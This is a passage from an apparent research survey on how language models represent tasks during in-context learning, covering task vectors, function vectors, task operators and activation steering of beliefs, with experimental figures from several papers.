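Language models learn in context in the behavioural sense, as the rise from 70.5% to 92.7% on SST2 shows. But examples in a prompt can help without the model fitting anything to them. The text "What is the capital of Germany?" could be followed by an answer or by another quiz question. A few earlier questions with answers make it clear that an answer should follow, and the model already learned in pretraining that the answer is Berlin. In the regression experiments, by contrast, the rule is new for every prompt, so the network has to infer it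 from the examples.

Changing the labels in a prompt's examples can test whether a model learns from those labels or only uses the examples to recognize the task, because a model that fits the labels should do worse when they are wrong. Dherin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which random labels did not dramatically reduce language models' performance, which suggests that the examples mainly helped the models recognize the task. They also cite later work in which larger models began to learn from switched labels. The evidence that language models fit the targets in their prompts therefore depends on the model and the task.

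The case for a gradient-descent learner with an identifiable loss is much weaker. Dai and colleagues' evidence does not establish that one exists, though the replies do not rule it out, since a small inner learner could occupy weights that nobody has tested. An experimenter who wants to edit a language model's targets should therefore first change the labels in the prompt. If the model's answers stay the same, the test gives no evidence that it is fitting those labels, and there may be no targets to edit.

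## What does a task vector represent?

Even if a language model runs no optimizer on the examples in its prompt, its activations must carry information about the task those examples show. A *task vector* is an activation vector that researchers extract from runs with examples and insert into a run without them to make the model perform the task. For example, a model given "hot → cold, up → down, fast →" can answer "slow". With an antonym vector inserted, it should give the same answer to "fast →" alone.

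### A vector from the separator token

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, divide in-context learning into two stages. The earlier layers compress the examples into a vector θ, and the later layers apply the rule that θ specifies to the query. In a normal run the stages could overlap, because the earlier layers can also read the query and the later layers can still read the examples. For antonyms, the following procedure keeps them apart:

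1. Write a prompt with several antonym pairs, then an unrelated dummy word and an arrow: "hot → cold, up → down, plum →".
2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ. It can't contain anything about the real query, which isn't in the prompt.
3. Run the model on "fast →", without examples, and overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with θ after layer L.
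4. Let the remaining layers finish and check whether the output is "slow".

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, using seven models released between 2021 and 2023. They chose L by testing every layer on separate data, and an intermediate layer worked best in every model. On average, the vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. The results for antonyms in five of the models were:

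| Model | Query alone | With the task vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| LLaMA 7B | 33% | 74% | 70% |
| LLaMA 13B | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| LLaMA 30B | 37% | 76% | 82% |
| Pythia 12B | 34% | 72% | 74% |

In this scheme, θ is an in-context estimate. Any loss would be part of how the layers before L produce θ, which the procedure does not reveal. θ also seems unlikely to be a store of targets, because a store would change whenever the example words changed. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each with different examples and a different dummy word, and the vectors clustered by task. When they converted the vector for French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B into vocabulary scores, the highest-scoring tokens included "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt.

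### A vector from attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with something simpler. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to a run without examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J this produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that carry the information:

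1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many antonym prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in some of these prompts, as in "hot → down, up → cold", so that the pairs no longer show a rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues selected 10 of the 448 heads.
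5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. The sum is the *function vector* for antonyms.
6. Add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

With this vector, GPT-J's accuracy on antonyms without examples was 48.2%. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples, so they measure how much of its ability the vector restores. They aren't comparable with Hendel and colleagues' figures, partly because GPT-J already got 43% of the antonyms in their test right without help. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

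The function vector is an estimate too. The selected heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, so they read the in-context targets, but averaging over many prompts removes the individual answers and leaves what the prompts have in common. For some tasks that includes the type of answer. The vector for plurals decodes to plural nouns such as "cards" and "stocks", while the one for antonyms decodes to words like "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". Encoding these words isn't enough to perform the task, though. Todd and colleagues constructed another vector to match the antonym vector's top 100 words, and its accuracy was only 4.8%.

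### Does the vector name a task the model already knows?

On one reading of these results, the vector works like the name of a procedure. The model learned in pretraining to produce antonyms, the examples identify antonyms as the task, and the vector carries that information to later layers. Inserting the vector would then select a finished solution, leaving the model nothing to optimize. Todd and colleagues similarly describe the vector as a trigger for a procedure that the model carries out.

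The vector can't perform the task by itself. If adding a vector v turned the representation of "hot" into that of "cold", and also turned "cold" into "hot", adding v twice would give back the original representation, which is possible only if v is zero. The later layers must therefore do something non-linear with the query word. Todd and colleagues found that the vector loses most of its effect when they add it in late layers, where little computation remains.

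The runs without examples point the same way, because the prompt then contains no targets that a learner could fit. But an inserted vector might still leave a learner running when there are examples to learn from. Hendel and colleagues tested prompts in which the examples contradict the vector:

| Examples in the prompt | Inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, with the vector |
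|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

Todd and colleagues' shuffled prompts are a similar test. GPT-J's accuracy on them was 39.1% without the function vector and 90.8% with it. If the later layers were still fitting the pairs in the prompt, the false pairs should have made the answers less accurate. The prompt did help, since accuracy with the vector but no examples was only 57.5%, but probably through its format and the type of answers in it.

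By the new-example test, the model behaves as if someone had overwritten its estimate. The insertion may come too late to affect the fitting, because by layer L the final arrow already contains the necessary information from the examples. These experiments therefore can't rule out a learner in the earlier layers, but they suggest that the vector isn't an objective for a learner in the later layers.

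More recently, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) looked for the named procedure inside the vector. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, they used *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than the whole activation. When they applied the autoencoder directly to a task vector from Gemma-1 2B, a small language model, it returned more than ten features on average. Most were irrelevant, and their sum had less effect than the original vector. They therefore adjusted the features' weights to maximize the model's accuracy on the task, with a penalty for using many features. This removed about 70% of the features and kept the vector's effect.

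Some of the remaining features were *task-execution features*. In prompts with examples, about 90% of their activation falls on the arrows, just before the model has to give an answer. They are also active in ordinary text. For example, the antonym feature responds to the "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", before the second word has appeared. Steering with a single feature usually improved one task without affecting unrelated ones, although the translation tasks shared a general feature and needed another for the language.

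Optimizing the weights for the task could have produced a combination that works through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, as happened with some directions found by distributed alignment search. The features' activity in ordinary text is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that optimization. An antonym feature that is also active in "hot and cold" can't be something the model worked out from the examples in one prompt, which fits the idea that a task vector names a task.

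Kharlapenko and colleagues also found *task-detection features*, which are active earlier in the prompt, where an example has just completed the task. Turning them off turned off the execution features. Evidence in the examples therefore affects the model's estimate of the task, which in turn affects the answer. No known part of this process scores how well a candidate task fits the examples.

The vector that controls the answer may not be the model's only representation of the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the heads that make up function vectors with heads whose activity represents a concept in the same way across prompt formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two sets come from similar layers, but their top 20 heads barely overlap. Patching between formats still identified the function-vector heads as the ones that drive the answer. Replacing a model's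 antonym vector could therefore change its output without changing every representation of "opposite" in the model.

### The vector as a blended example

The opposite reading is that the vector carries data, which the later layers then fit. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for this. It proposes that a task vector acts as a single example, formed as a weighted mixture of the examples in the prompt. For a linear rule without noise, any such mixture is also a valid example. An equal mixture of (1, 2) and (2, 4) is (1.5, 3), which also lies on y = 2x.

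Dong and colleagues analysed linear transformers trained on prompts of the form x, →, y, where the arrow is an empty token. They proved that some critical points of the training loss, which are weights where its gradient is zero, have the following structure. The first layer joins each x to its y and writes a mixture of all the examples at each arrow. Later layers then perform a variant of gradient descent with each arrow as an additional example. The weights of their trained networks matched this structure. When they inserted the mixture into a prompt containing only a query, the network did about as well as with one real example.

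If so, the vector holds an input and an in-context target. Inserting it gives the inner learner new data without changing its loss, and some optimization happens afterward.

The account also predicts a limit. One gradient step from zero on a single example (x̃, ỹ) leads to a matrix proportional to ỹx̃ᵀ. This matrix has rank one and sends every input to a multiple of ỹ. Now suppose the task is to change the case of a letter, with "a" represented as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1). The matrix must turn each into the other. With both examples in the prompt, one step gives

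```
⎡ 0  1 ⎤
⎣ 1  0 ⎦
```

which does exactly that. But an equal mixture of the two examples has (½, ½) as both its input and its target, and one step on it gives

```
    ⎡ 1  1 ⎤
¼ × ⎣ 1  1 ⎦
```

which turns "a" into (¼, ¼), halfway between the two letters.

Other mixtures can't do it exactly either. If a rank-one matrix W satisfies y = Wx and x = Wy, then x and y are both multiples of one vector, so x = cy for some number c. Then y = Wx = cWy = cx = c²y, so c is 1 or −1. The only possible two-way mappings are therefore copying (x = y) and negation (x = −y).

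Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt:

| Two-way task | With examples | With the task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Change the case of a letter | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense ↔ "-ing" form | 80% | 41% |
| Singular ↔ plural | 76% | 51% |
| Copy | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

For letters, the vector often led to the right letter in the wrong case. When each direction was tested separately, converting lowercase to uppercase worked 91% of the time, and the reverse worked 99% of the time. Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, as predicted if a word and its antonym have roughly opposite representations.

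The experiment shows that an inserted vector often fails on two-way tasks. It is weaker support for the proposed reason, because the outputs of a rank-one matrix all lie on a single line. If a model scored every letter against such an output, only two letters could ever come first, one at each end of the line. A literal rank-one map therefore couldn't turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 capitals, which the vector did with 91% accuracy. In the two-letter case, on the other hand, the limit disappears if the right letter only has to score highest. The rank-one matrix

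```
⎡ −1   1 ⎤
⎣  1  −1 ⎦
```

turns "a" into (−1, 1) and "A" into (1, −1), so the correct letter wins both times.

The same results are easy to explain if the vector is a name for a task. "Make it uppercase" and "make it lowercase" are separate tasks, and a vector extracted from a mixed prompt might represent either one or a mixture of both. The dummy word could also matter, because the right direction depends on the case of the letter and the vector never contains the real query. Copying and finding an antonym are each the same task in both directions, so one name is enough.

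Some of Dong and colleagues' other results fit the mixture better. When they changed one example at a time, later examples moved the vector more, in a pattern close to the weights their theory predicts. A name wouldn't need such weights, although the process that computes it might still rely more on recent examples. In Llama-13B, average accuracy with a four-example prompt was 81.5% with no vector inserted, 84.7% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 85.6% with vectors at every arrow, so the additional vectors gave only a small gain.

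The idea that the vector is equivalent to one example also fits the larger model less well. On linguistic tasks such as tenses and plurals, Llama-13B's accuracy was 56.2% with one real example and 85.2% with only the vector. A mixture of ten examples may be more informative than any one of them, but the vector would also do better than one example if it indicated the task directly.

A task vector could carry some information about a rule absent from pretraining if it is a mixture of examples, but not if it is a name for a rule the model has already learned. Tests on antonyms, plurals, capitals and translations can't distinguish these two readings because pretraining covers all of them.

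### Operators that scale as well as add

In October 2026, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, proposed replacing the single vector with a larger set of edits. They start from what examples do to an attention head. Since attention weights add up to 1, any attention that goes to the examples is lost to the rest of the prompt. If u′ is what the head would output without attending to the examples, its actual output is

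u = s·u′ + b,

where s is the share of attention left for the other tokens and b is the weighted sum of values from the examples. Suppose the examples take 60% of the attention, their values average 10, and u′ is 5. Then the output is 0.4 × 5 + 6 = 8.

This identity holds for every softmax head and every prompt, so like the weight change that Dherin and colleagues derived, it can't reveal an objective. The empirical claim is that s and b stay fairly stable across the queries of one task. A *task operator* consists of the averages of s and b for every head, taken at each position of the fixed template and pooled over the words of the query and over the words of the answer. To replay it, Xiong and colleagues run the model without examples, multiply each head's output by s and add b. The added part is the same for every query, but the scaling acts on whatever the head has just computed. They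 extracted all the edits from eight examples and tested them on current open models, including Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Query alone | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% | 68.8% |
| Uppercase | 0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a sequence | 0% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Remove duplicates | 0% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
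| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 58.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% | 90.8% |

The improvement is clearest for reversing a sequence, where the answer depends on the whole query. The operator generally doesn't help on tasks where the examples don't, which suggests that it reproduces the examples' effect rather than improving performance in general.

Scaling explains only part of this. When Xiong and colleagues applied the operator only to the fixed template text, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on reversal fell from 39.1% to 7.8%, so most of that success depended on also editing the words of the query and answer. With either the scaling or the added part alone, accuracy on all five non-reasoning tasks fell to zero. They take this as evidence that a fixed addition isn't sufficient. But an ordinary task vector, which is also a fixed replacement, reached 92.2% on the uppercase task in the same model. A more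 cautious conclusion is that these particular edits need both parts to work. None of the eight tasks is a two-way mapping like changing case, so the results don't show whether scaling escapes the limit that Dong and colleagues describe.

A task operator stores the average effect of having read the examples, at many places in the network rather than one. It contains no rule for scoring a fit. The added part b is a weighted sum of value vectors, which would include the targets in a gradient-descent layer. But averaging fixes b before the new query arrives, so adding another example to the prompt wouldn't update the stored numbers. Replaying the operator overwrites intermediate estimates throughout the network.

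### Vectors for rules that are new in every prompt

Small transformers trained on regression get a new rule in every prompt, so a task vector that only named a familiar task wouldn't be enough for them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for task vectors in such networks in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. Their main network had three layers and was given up to 63 examples of y = w·x, where w is a vector of six numbers. They copied the activation at the latest y into a placeholder token at the start of a prompt that contained only a query. The network's squared error was then about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, so the vector carried a good deal of information about w, though less than the full context did.

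The vector usually formed after the second layer. In that layer, each y attended to itself and to the previous y, and each x attended to the y before it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the network stores its information about the task at the y's, updates it with every example, and reads it when the next query arrives. That information is an in-context estimate, and apparently a running one, so overwriting it could also change later predictions, as with the running average in the new-example test.

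However, task vectors did not form reliably. In eight-layer networks, the inserted vector did barely better than guessing, although the networks learned well from examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks can solve the regression again for each query and so rely less on a stored estimate. In some networks, the vector was clearest after about four examples and then faded as the information spread over the context. Yang and colleagues found no task vector when they put an arrow between each x and y, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. Failing to find a task vector is therefore weak evidence that a network has no inner learner.

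Training can also force the vector to form. Yang and colleagues added a second loss to the usual one, which measures the network's error when it is given only a query and a vector taken from a chosen layer. If the layer wasn't too early, the network then predicted nearly as well from the vector as from the full context. Since w is different in every prompt, a vector that accurate has to contain the fitted weights. On a task with whole numbers, these networks also performed better when the rule changed in the middle of the prompt. Training a network this way could put the estimate in a known place, where it is easy to edit, so that nobody has to search for it afterwards.

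In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) found a representation that comes closer to part of a loss. In their regression task, w has 16 numbers, but only four are non-zero, and these always form one of four fixed groups. Finding w takes only about four examples when the group is known, but may take as many as 16 when it isn't.

Early in training, a 12-layer transformer had similar activations for all four groups and behaved like a regression over all 16 numbers. Then one group's activations separated from the rest at layer 5, and the network switched to a four-number regression for that group. By the end, all four groups had separated, and the network used a separate four-number regression for each. To test the connection between activations and behavior, Han and colleagues replaced layer-5 activations with their average for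 a chosen group. At the end of training, using the correct group's average reduced the error, while using any other group's average raised it considerably.

The group is an estimate, because the network infers it from the examples. But it also restricts the fit that follows. Regression on four of the 16 numbers minimizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + Σⱼ λⱼwⱼ²,

with λⱼ equal to zero for those four numbers and extremely large for the other 12. Changing the group changes the penalties, so an edit at layer 5 could make the network fit the same targets under a different loss. The squared error would stay, as in the case of an internal noise estimate.

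The patching results give this some support. An average over many prompts contains no information about the w of any particular prompt, yet the network predicted well with the correct group's average inserted, so it must have obtained w from the rest of the context. The patch apparently determined which numbers to fit, and the network then did the fitting, so the patch seems to do more than name a finished solution.

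The errors after a wrong patch are harder to interpret, because the network would predict badly whether it had fitted the wrong four numbers or the patch had damaged it. Comparing its predictions with those of a regression on the wrong four numbers could distinguish these cases.

Separate representations formed only where they were necessary. Han and colleagues trained another transformer on a mixture of linear, sparse linear, leaky-ReLU (linear with a bend) and quadratic regression. It learned all but the quadratic kind, yet its activations for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads one by one showed that the three kinds it had learned used many of the same heads. The transformer seems to have used one algorithm for all three, so it would not have needed to represent which kind it was given.

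Han and colleagues also measured how clearly the middle layers of language models distinguish similar tasks. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models of 2 to 70 billion parameters and two sets of six tasks. One set asks for the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence, and the other applies an unstated logical operation, such as OR or XOR, to two binary numbers. The inputs look alike within each set, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Models were more accurate on tasks that could be decoded better from their activations, and fine-tuning the earlier layers improved both decoding and accuracy more than fine-tuning the later ones did. Errors in these models can therefore come from inferring the task poorly as well as from executing it poorly. For example, if the activations for OR and XOR are nearly the same, the later layers can't reliably apply the right operation,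 even if the model can perform both.

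## How does learning change when the task representation is edited?

Inserting a task vector can make a network perform a task, but it doesn't show what the network would do with the next example. To test that, an experimenter has to know what the network should believe after every example, with and without the edit. Yan and colleagues made this possible by training small transformers on random sequences for which they could calculate the correct predictions:

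- A dice sequence contains repeated rolls of one biased six-sided die.
- A regression sequence contains pairs (x, y) that follow one linear rule with six weights, plus noise.
- A Markov sequence is a string of symbols from a set of six, where the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. A table of these probabilities, the *transition matrix*, defines the task.

Each basic experiment used only three dice, three sets of weights or three transition matrices. The sequences aren't labeled with the die, weights or matrix that generated them, so the network has to infer which it was.

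### A belief as a mixture of task vectors

Yan and colleagues define the task vector for task k as a difference between two averages,

θₖ = (average activation in sequences from task k) − (average activation over all tasks),

taken late in the sequence, when the data have made the task clear. Because of the subtraction, the three vectors add up to zero. They therefore lie in a plane, where they form the corners of a triangle. Earlier in a sequence, the activation should be a mixture,

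h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + ν,

where μ is the average activation at that position, ν encodes the current symbol, and the proportions β₁, β₂ and β₃ are non-negative and add up to 1. With equal proportions the task vectors cancel, which puts the activation at the centre of the triangle. As evidence for one task builds up, the activation should move towards that task's corner.

The hypothesis is that these proportions are close to the Bayesian posterior probabilities of the tasks. Suppose there are only two dice, equally likely to be chosen, and die A lands on six half of the time while die B does so one time in ten. After a single six, A is five times as likely as B, so the probabilities are 5/6 and 1/6. The probability that the next roll is also a six is then 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.43. A network that fits the hypothesis would mix the two task vectors in about the same proportions, 5/6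 and 1/6.

The trained networks came close to this in their middle layers. At layer 3 of the Markov network, the proportions predicted the exact posterior with an R² of 0.98, and the largest proportion always belonged to the most probable task. Clustering the activations without the researchers' labels gave almost the same three vectors, so the corners don't depend on those labels. Mixtures fit less well near the output, explaining only 60% and 52% of the variation in the activations in the last two layers of the Markov network, because those layers are increasingly devoted to predicting the next symbol.

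### Setting the proportions

The match with the posterior is a correlation, so Yan and colleagues also edited the proportions. At each position, they replaced only the part of the activation in the plane of the triangle with a random mixture of the three task vectors. If the network uses the proportions as its posterior over the tasks, its output should become a mixture of the three tasks' predictions in the inserted proportions.

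The outputs moved towards these mixtures. The KL divergence between the two, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical, fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the root-mean-square error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. The regression edit is the least precise of the three, because 1.1 is large compared with the outputs' standard deviation of about 2.4, which results from six weights with a variance of 1.

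Steering the Markov network to each mixture left a divergence of 0.062. As a control, steering it to only the most likely task in each mixture left 0.092, so the network blends its known tasks and does not just switch to the nearest one. In a second control, described earlier, steering failed because the corners were assigned to the wrong tasks. Even its worst result, 0.198, is below the unedited network's 0.233, probably because the unedited network is usually confident in one task, which is further from a random mixture than another mixture would be. The wrong corners are therefore a better baseline than the unedited network.

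To apply the new-example test, return to the two dice and set the proportions to 1/6 for A and 5/6 for B after the first six. The predicted probability of another six drops from 0.43 to 0.17. If the next roll is also a six, the prediction after it depends on what has happened to the edited belief:

| After the second six | Probability of another six |
|---|---|
| The network updates the edited belief | 0.30 |
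| The experimenter sets the proportions to 1/6 and 5/6 again | 0.17 |
| The network recomputes its belief from both rolls | 0.48 |

Yan and colleagues set the proportions at every position, so new evidence could not change them. Their experiment shows that predictions depend on the proportions, but not whether the network could keep learning after its belief was edited.

In the regression task, this edit overwrites the result of scoring the candidates, which is an in-context estimate, and leaves the in-context loss unchanged. As in the Bayesian account of ridge regression, a weight vector whose squared errors add up to E has a likelihood proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. Squared error therefore ranks the three known candidates. Suppose there are two candidate slopes, 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, as the researchers used, and the only example is x = 1, y =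 2.1. The squared errors are 1.21 and 0.81, so the slope of 3 is about 2.2 times as likely as the slope of 1, and the prediction for another x = 1 is 2.38. An edit that sets the proportions for slopes 1 and 3 to 1 and 0 lowers the prediction to 1, but both squared errors stay the same.

The range of possible edits is also narrow. Mixing slopes 1 and 3 gives a slope between them, so no mixture of the two makes the network predict with a slope of 5. Every target in the experiment was a combination of tasks from training.

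### Separate mechanisms for known and new tasks

A plane has two dimensions, but it takes five numbers to describe an arbitrary six-sided die and 30 to describe a transition matrix for six symbols. A network that can handle new dice must therefore represent them outside the plane. Yan and colleagues proved a version of this argument. If tasks vary in many more ways than the plane has dimensions, and the network's predictions are accurate and change smoothly with its activations, some of those activations must lie well outside the plane. The proof doesn't determine in which direction they lie.

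To get networks that handle both known and new tasks, the researchers used three common tasks for 90% of the training sequences and a pool of up to 1,024 rare tasks for the remaining 10%. With large pools, the networks learned to predict sequences from tasks that were in neither group. This seems to depend more on how little data each rare task gets than on the number of tasks. When the researchers kept each rare task's share of the data constant, a Markov network with 256 rare tasks in its pool still relied on memorized tasks.

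In networks with large pools, the activations for new tasks were nearly perpendicular to the plane of the common tasks. To test whether the two kinds of task really depend on different parts of the activations, the researchers subtracted either the component in the plane or the component in a second subspace, perpendicular to it. They found this second subspace by optimization on held-out sequences from the rare tasks. The table gives the resulting increase in loss as a percentage of what the network normally gains from its context:

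| Network | Plane subtracted: common tasks | Plane subtracted: new tasks | Second subspace subtracted: common tasks | Second subspace subtracted: new tasks | Random directions subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% | 2.9% |
| Markov | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% | 3.0% |
| Regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 1.9% |

At 100%, the network does no better than it would without context, and above 100% it does worse. Each subtraction harms one kind of task and has little effect on the other, which is strong evidence that the network uses different parts of its activations for the two kinds.

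For new tasks, however, the evidence shows only that editing can impair learning. Yan and colleagues subtracted the component in the second subspace but did not set it to the values for a chosen new task. They subtracted more than the whole component, which reverses its sign and is a stronger intervention than erasing it. By the new-example test, the edited network stopped learning new tasks, so it lost competence rather than changing its objective.

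Setting the second subspace looks feasible, because the researchers could read running statistics of the context from it with a linear probe. In the dice task, these would be the frequencies of the six faces. If all dice are equally likely beforehand, ten rolls with two sixes imply a probability of (2 + 1)/(10 + 6) ≈ 0.19 that the next roll is a six. Suppose an experimenter changed the stored count to eight sixes, which raises the probability to 9/16 ≈ 0.56, and the next roll was a six. The network would then predict 10/17 ≈ 0.59 if it updates the stored count, or 4/17 ≈ 0.24 if it recomputes the count from the actual rolls. This edit could in principle select any die, not only mixtures of three known dice.

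Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar division and traced how each mechanism works. They trained two-layer transformers on K Markov chains with ten states. When a network had memorized its chains, the first layer encoded each pair of neighbouring states, and the attention in the second layer averaged these encodings over the sequence,

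φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ),

where λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) is the encoding of one pair. The last part of the network then combined φ with the current state to predict the next one. The researchers call φ a task vector. They could decode the probabilities of the known chains from it, but it didn't directly encode the transition counts.

They also patched φ from a sequence generated by chain B into one generated by chain A. The network then predicted the next state by applying B's transition matrix to the current state in the A sequence, so the patch transferred a rule and not just a prediction already computed for the B sequence.

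Such a patch cannot affect the next example, because a two-layer transformer has no attention after the second layer's to carry the patched φ to another position. At the next state, the network averages the original pairs again and returns to chain A. To make the change last, an experimenter would have to edit the pair encodings. Shifting all n of them by the difference between the two task vectors would move φ from A to B. After k more pairs without the edit, only n/(n + k) of that shift would remain, so 50 new pairs would halve the effect of 50 edited ones.

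For chains that were not in training, Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit. It finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them. If the sequence so far is C D E C F C, C was followed once by D and once by F, so the circuit predicts each with probability one half. At this point it has computed a prediction for C but no summary of the whole transition matrix, so an edit to its output would change only that prediction. Changing the rule it applies would require changing the recorded successors of many states, which are its in-context targets. The researchers replaced connections in this circuit with their average values to find which ones mattered, but they patched task vectors only in the memorizing circuits.

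The training data doesn't always determine which circuit a network has. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorized them, and networks trained on more learned the general method. Near that threshold, networks trained on the same chains could do either, depending on their starting weights. Above it, a network could later drift back to memorizing, which the researchers estimate happens for up to about 7,000 chains. So an edit to a task vector may work in one network but have no task vector to act on in another trained on the same data, or in the same network at another stage of training.

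### A task without a task vector

The triangle also requires the network to be able to compress its context into a short summary. Yan and colleagues built a task where it cannot. Each hidden task is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of ten opening and ten closing brackets. A shorter balanced string is (()()). The brackets of one string appear in order at random places in a sequence of random digits, and the network has to predict what comes next.

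For dice, the task and the current symbol predicted the late activations almost completely. In the bracket task, knowing the string and its last three brackets left nearly all of the variation unexplained at positions where a bracket had to match a distant one. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% unexplained, and only the full history of brackets brought this down to about 3%.

A single average per task therefore poorly describes what the network stores, and overwriting the stored information with one fixed vector would give later layers the wrong history. The problem comes from dependence on earlier symbols without any fixed limit, not from memory in general. When the next symbol in a Markov chain depended on up to ten previous symbols, the triangle and the separation between known and new tasks both persisted. It isn't known how much natural text has such unlimited dependence.

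### Steering a language model's belief

In pretrained language models, the evidence for mixtures of task vectors is observational. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements that one of three personas might make. As the number of statements rose from 0 to 128, the right persona's proportion in the mixture rose from 1/3 to 0.95. Nobody knows the model's prior over personas, so there is no exact posterior to compare this with. The researchers write that causal tests in pretrained models, including steering along these persona vectors, remain to be done.

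Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) had already steered the same model with a different kind of persona vector in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked it questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions, answered as a particular persona would answer them. The personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes life has no meaning, all of which the model is normally reluctant to adopt. Half the persona's answers were "yes" and half were "no", so a general tendency to agree would not count as adopting the persona.

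The steering vector was the average activation for answers that fit the persona minus the average for answers that didn't. The researchers added m times this vector at one layer, and varied both m and the number of examples N. They then described the results with one equation for the log-odds of a persona-consistent answer, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its probability:

log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α).

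By Bayes's rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing data are the prior odds times the strength of the evidence, so their logarithms add. Here b is the model's prior log-odds and γN^(1−α) is the evidence from N examples. The exponent is below 1 because each new example adds less evidence than the one before. If the model represents its belief along a direction in its activations, adding m times that direction changes the log-odds by am, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe steering as a change of prior.

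Take the made-up values b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, which give log-odds of 2m − 6 + √N. Without steering, 16 examples give log-odds of −2, or a probability of 12%. Steering with m = 1 adds 2 to the log-odds and raises the probability to 50%. With no examples, the same steering raises the probability only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Steering that has little effect in a short prompt can therefore have a large effect in a longer one.

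The behaviour flips where the log-odds are zero, which happens at

N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

In the example, this is (6 − 2m)², so the model needs 36 examples without steering, 16 with m = 1 and 64 with m = −1.

On steering strengths left out of the fit, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's probabilities and 0.97 with the points where its behaviour flipped. These figures were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched after fewer examples, and the correlation for its probabilities was also 0.98. However, the equation has four adjustable numbers and describes averages over many prompts. A high correlation is also easier to get than a precise match when probabilities follow an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1.

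The new-example test applies directly, because the researchers measured how the steered model responded as examples were added. Other edits could have the same effect as steering at 16 examples but would differ from it later. With the made-up values, they give these log-odds:

| Edit | 16 examples | 36 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
| Add 2 to the log-odds | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) | 4 (98%) |
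| Hold the log-odds at 0 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| Count the evidence 1.5 times | 0 (50%) | 3 (95%) | 6 (99.8%) |

The additive equation fits well, which supports the second row. Steering moved the learning curve left or right, and the model kept learning from its examples. This is better evidence that learning stayed intact than a single changed answer would be, and it comes from a pretrained model.

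It is less clear that steering changed a prior. The equation is a sum, so it fits equally well if steering adds its constant after the model has processed the examples. An experimenter could test this by steering while the model processes the examples and stopping before the final question. Steering's effect on the answer would persist if it had shifted a belief the model stored, and disappear if it only added a constant at the end.

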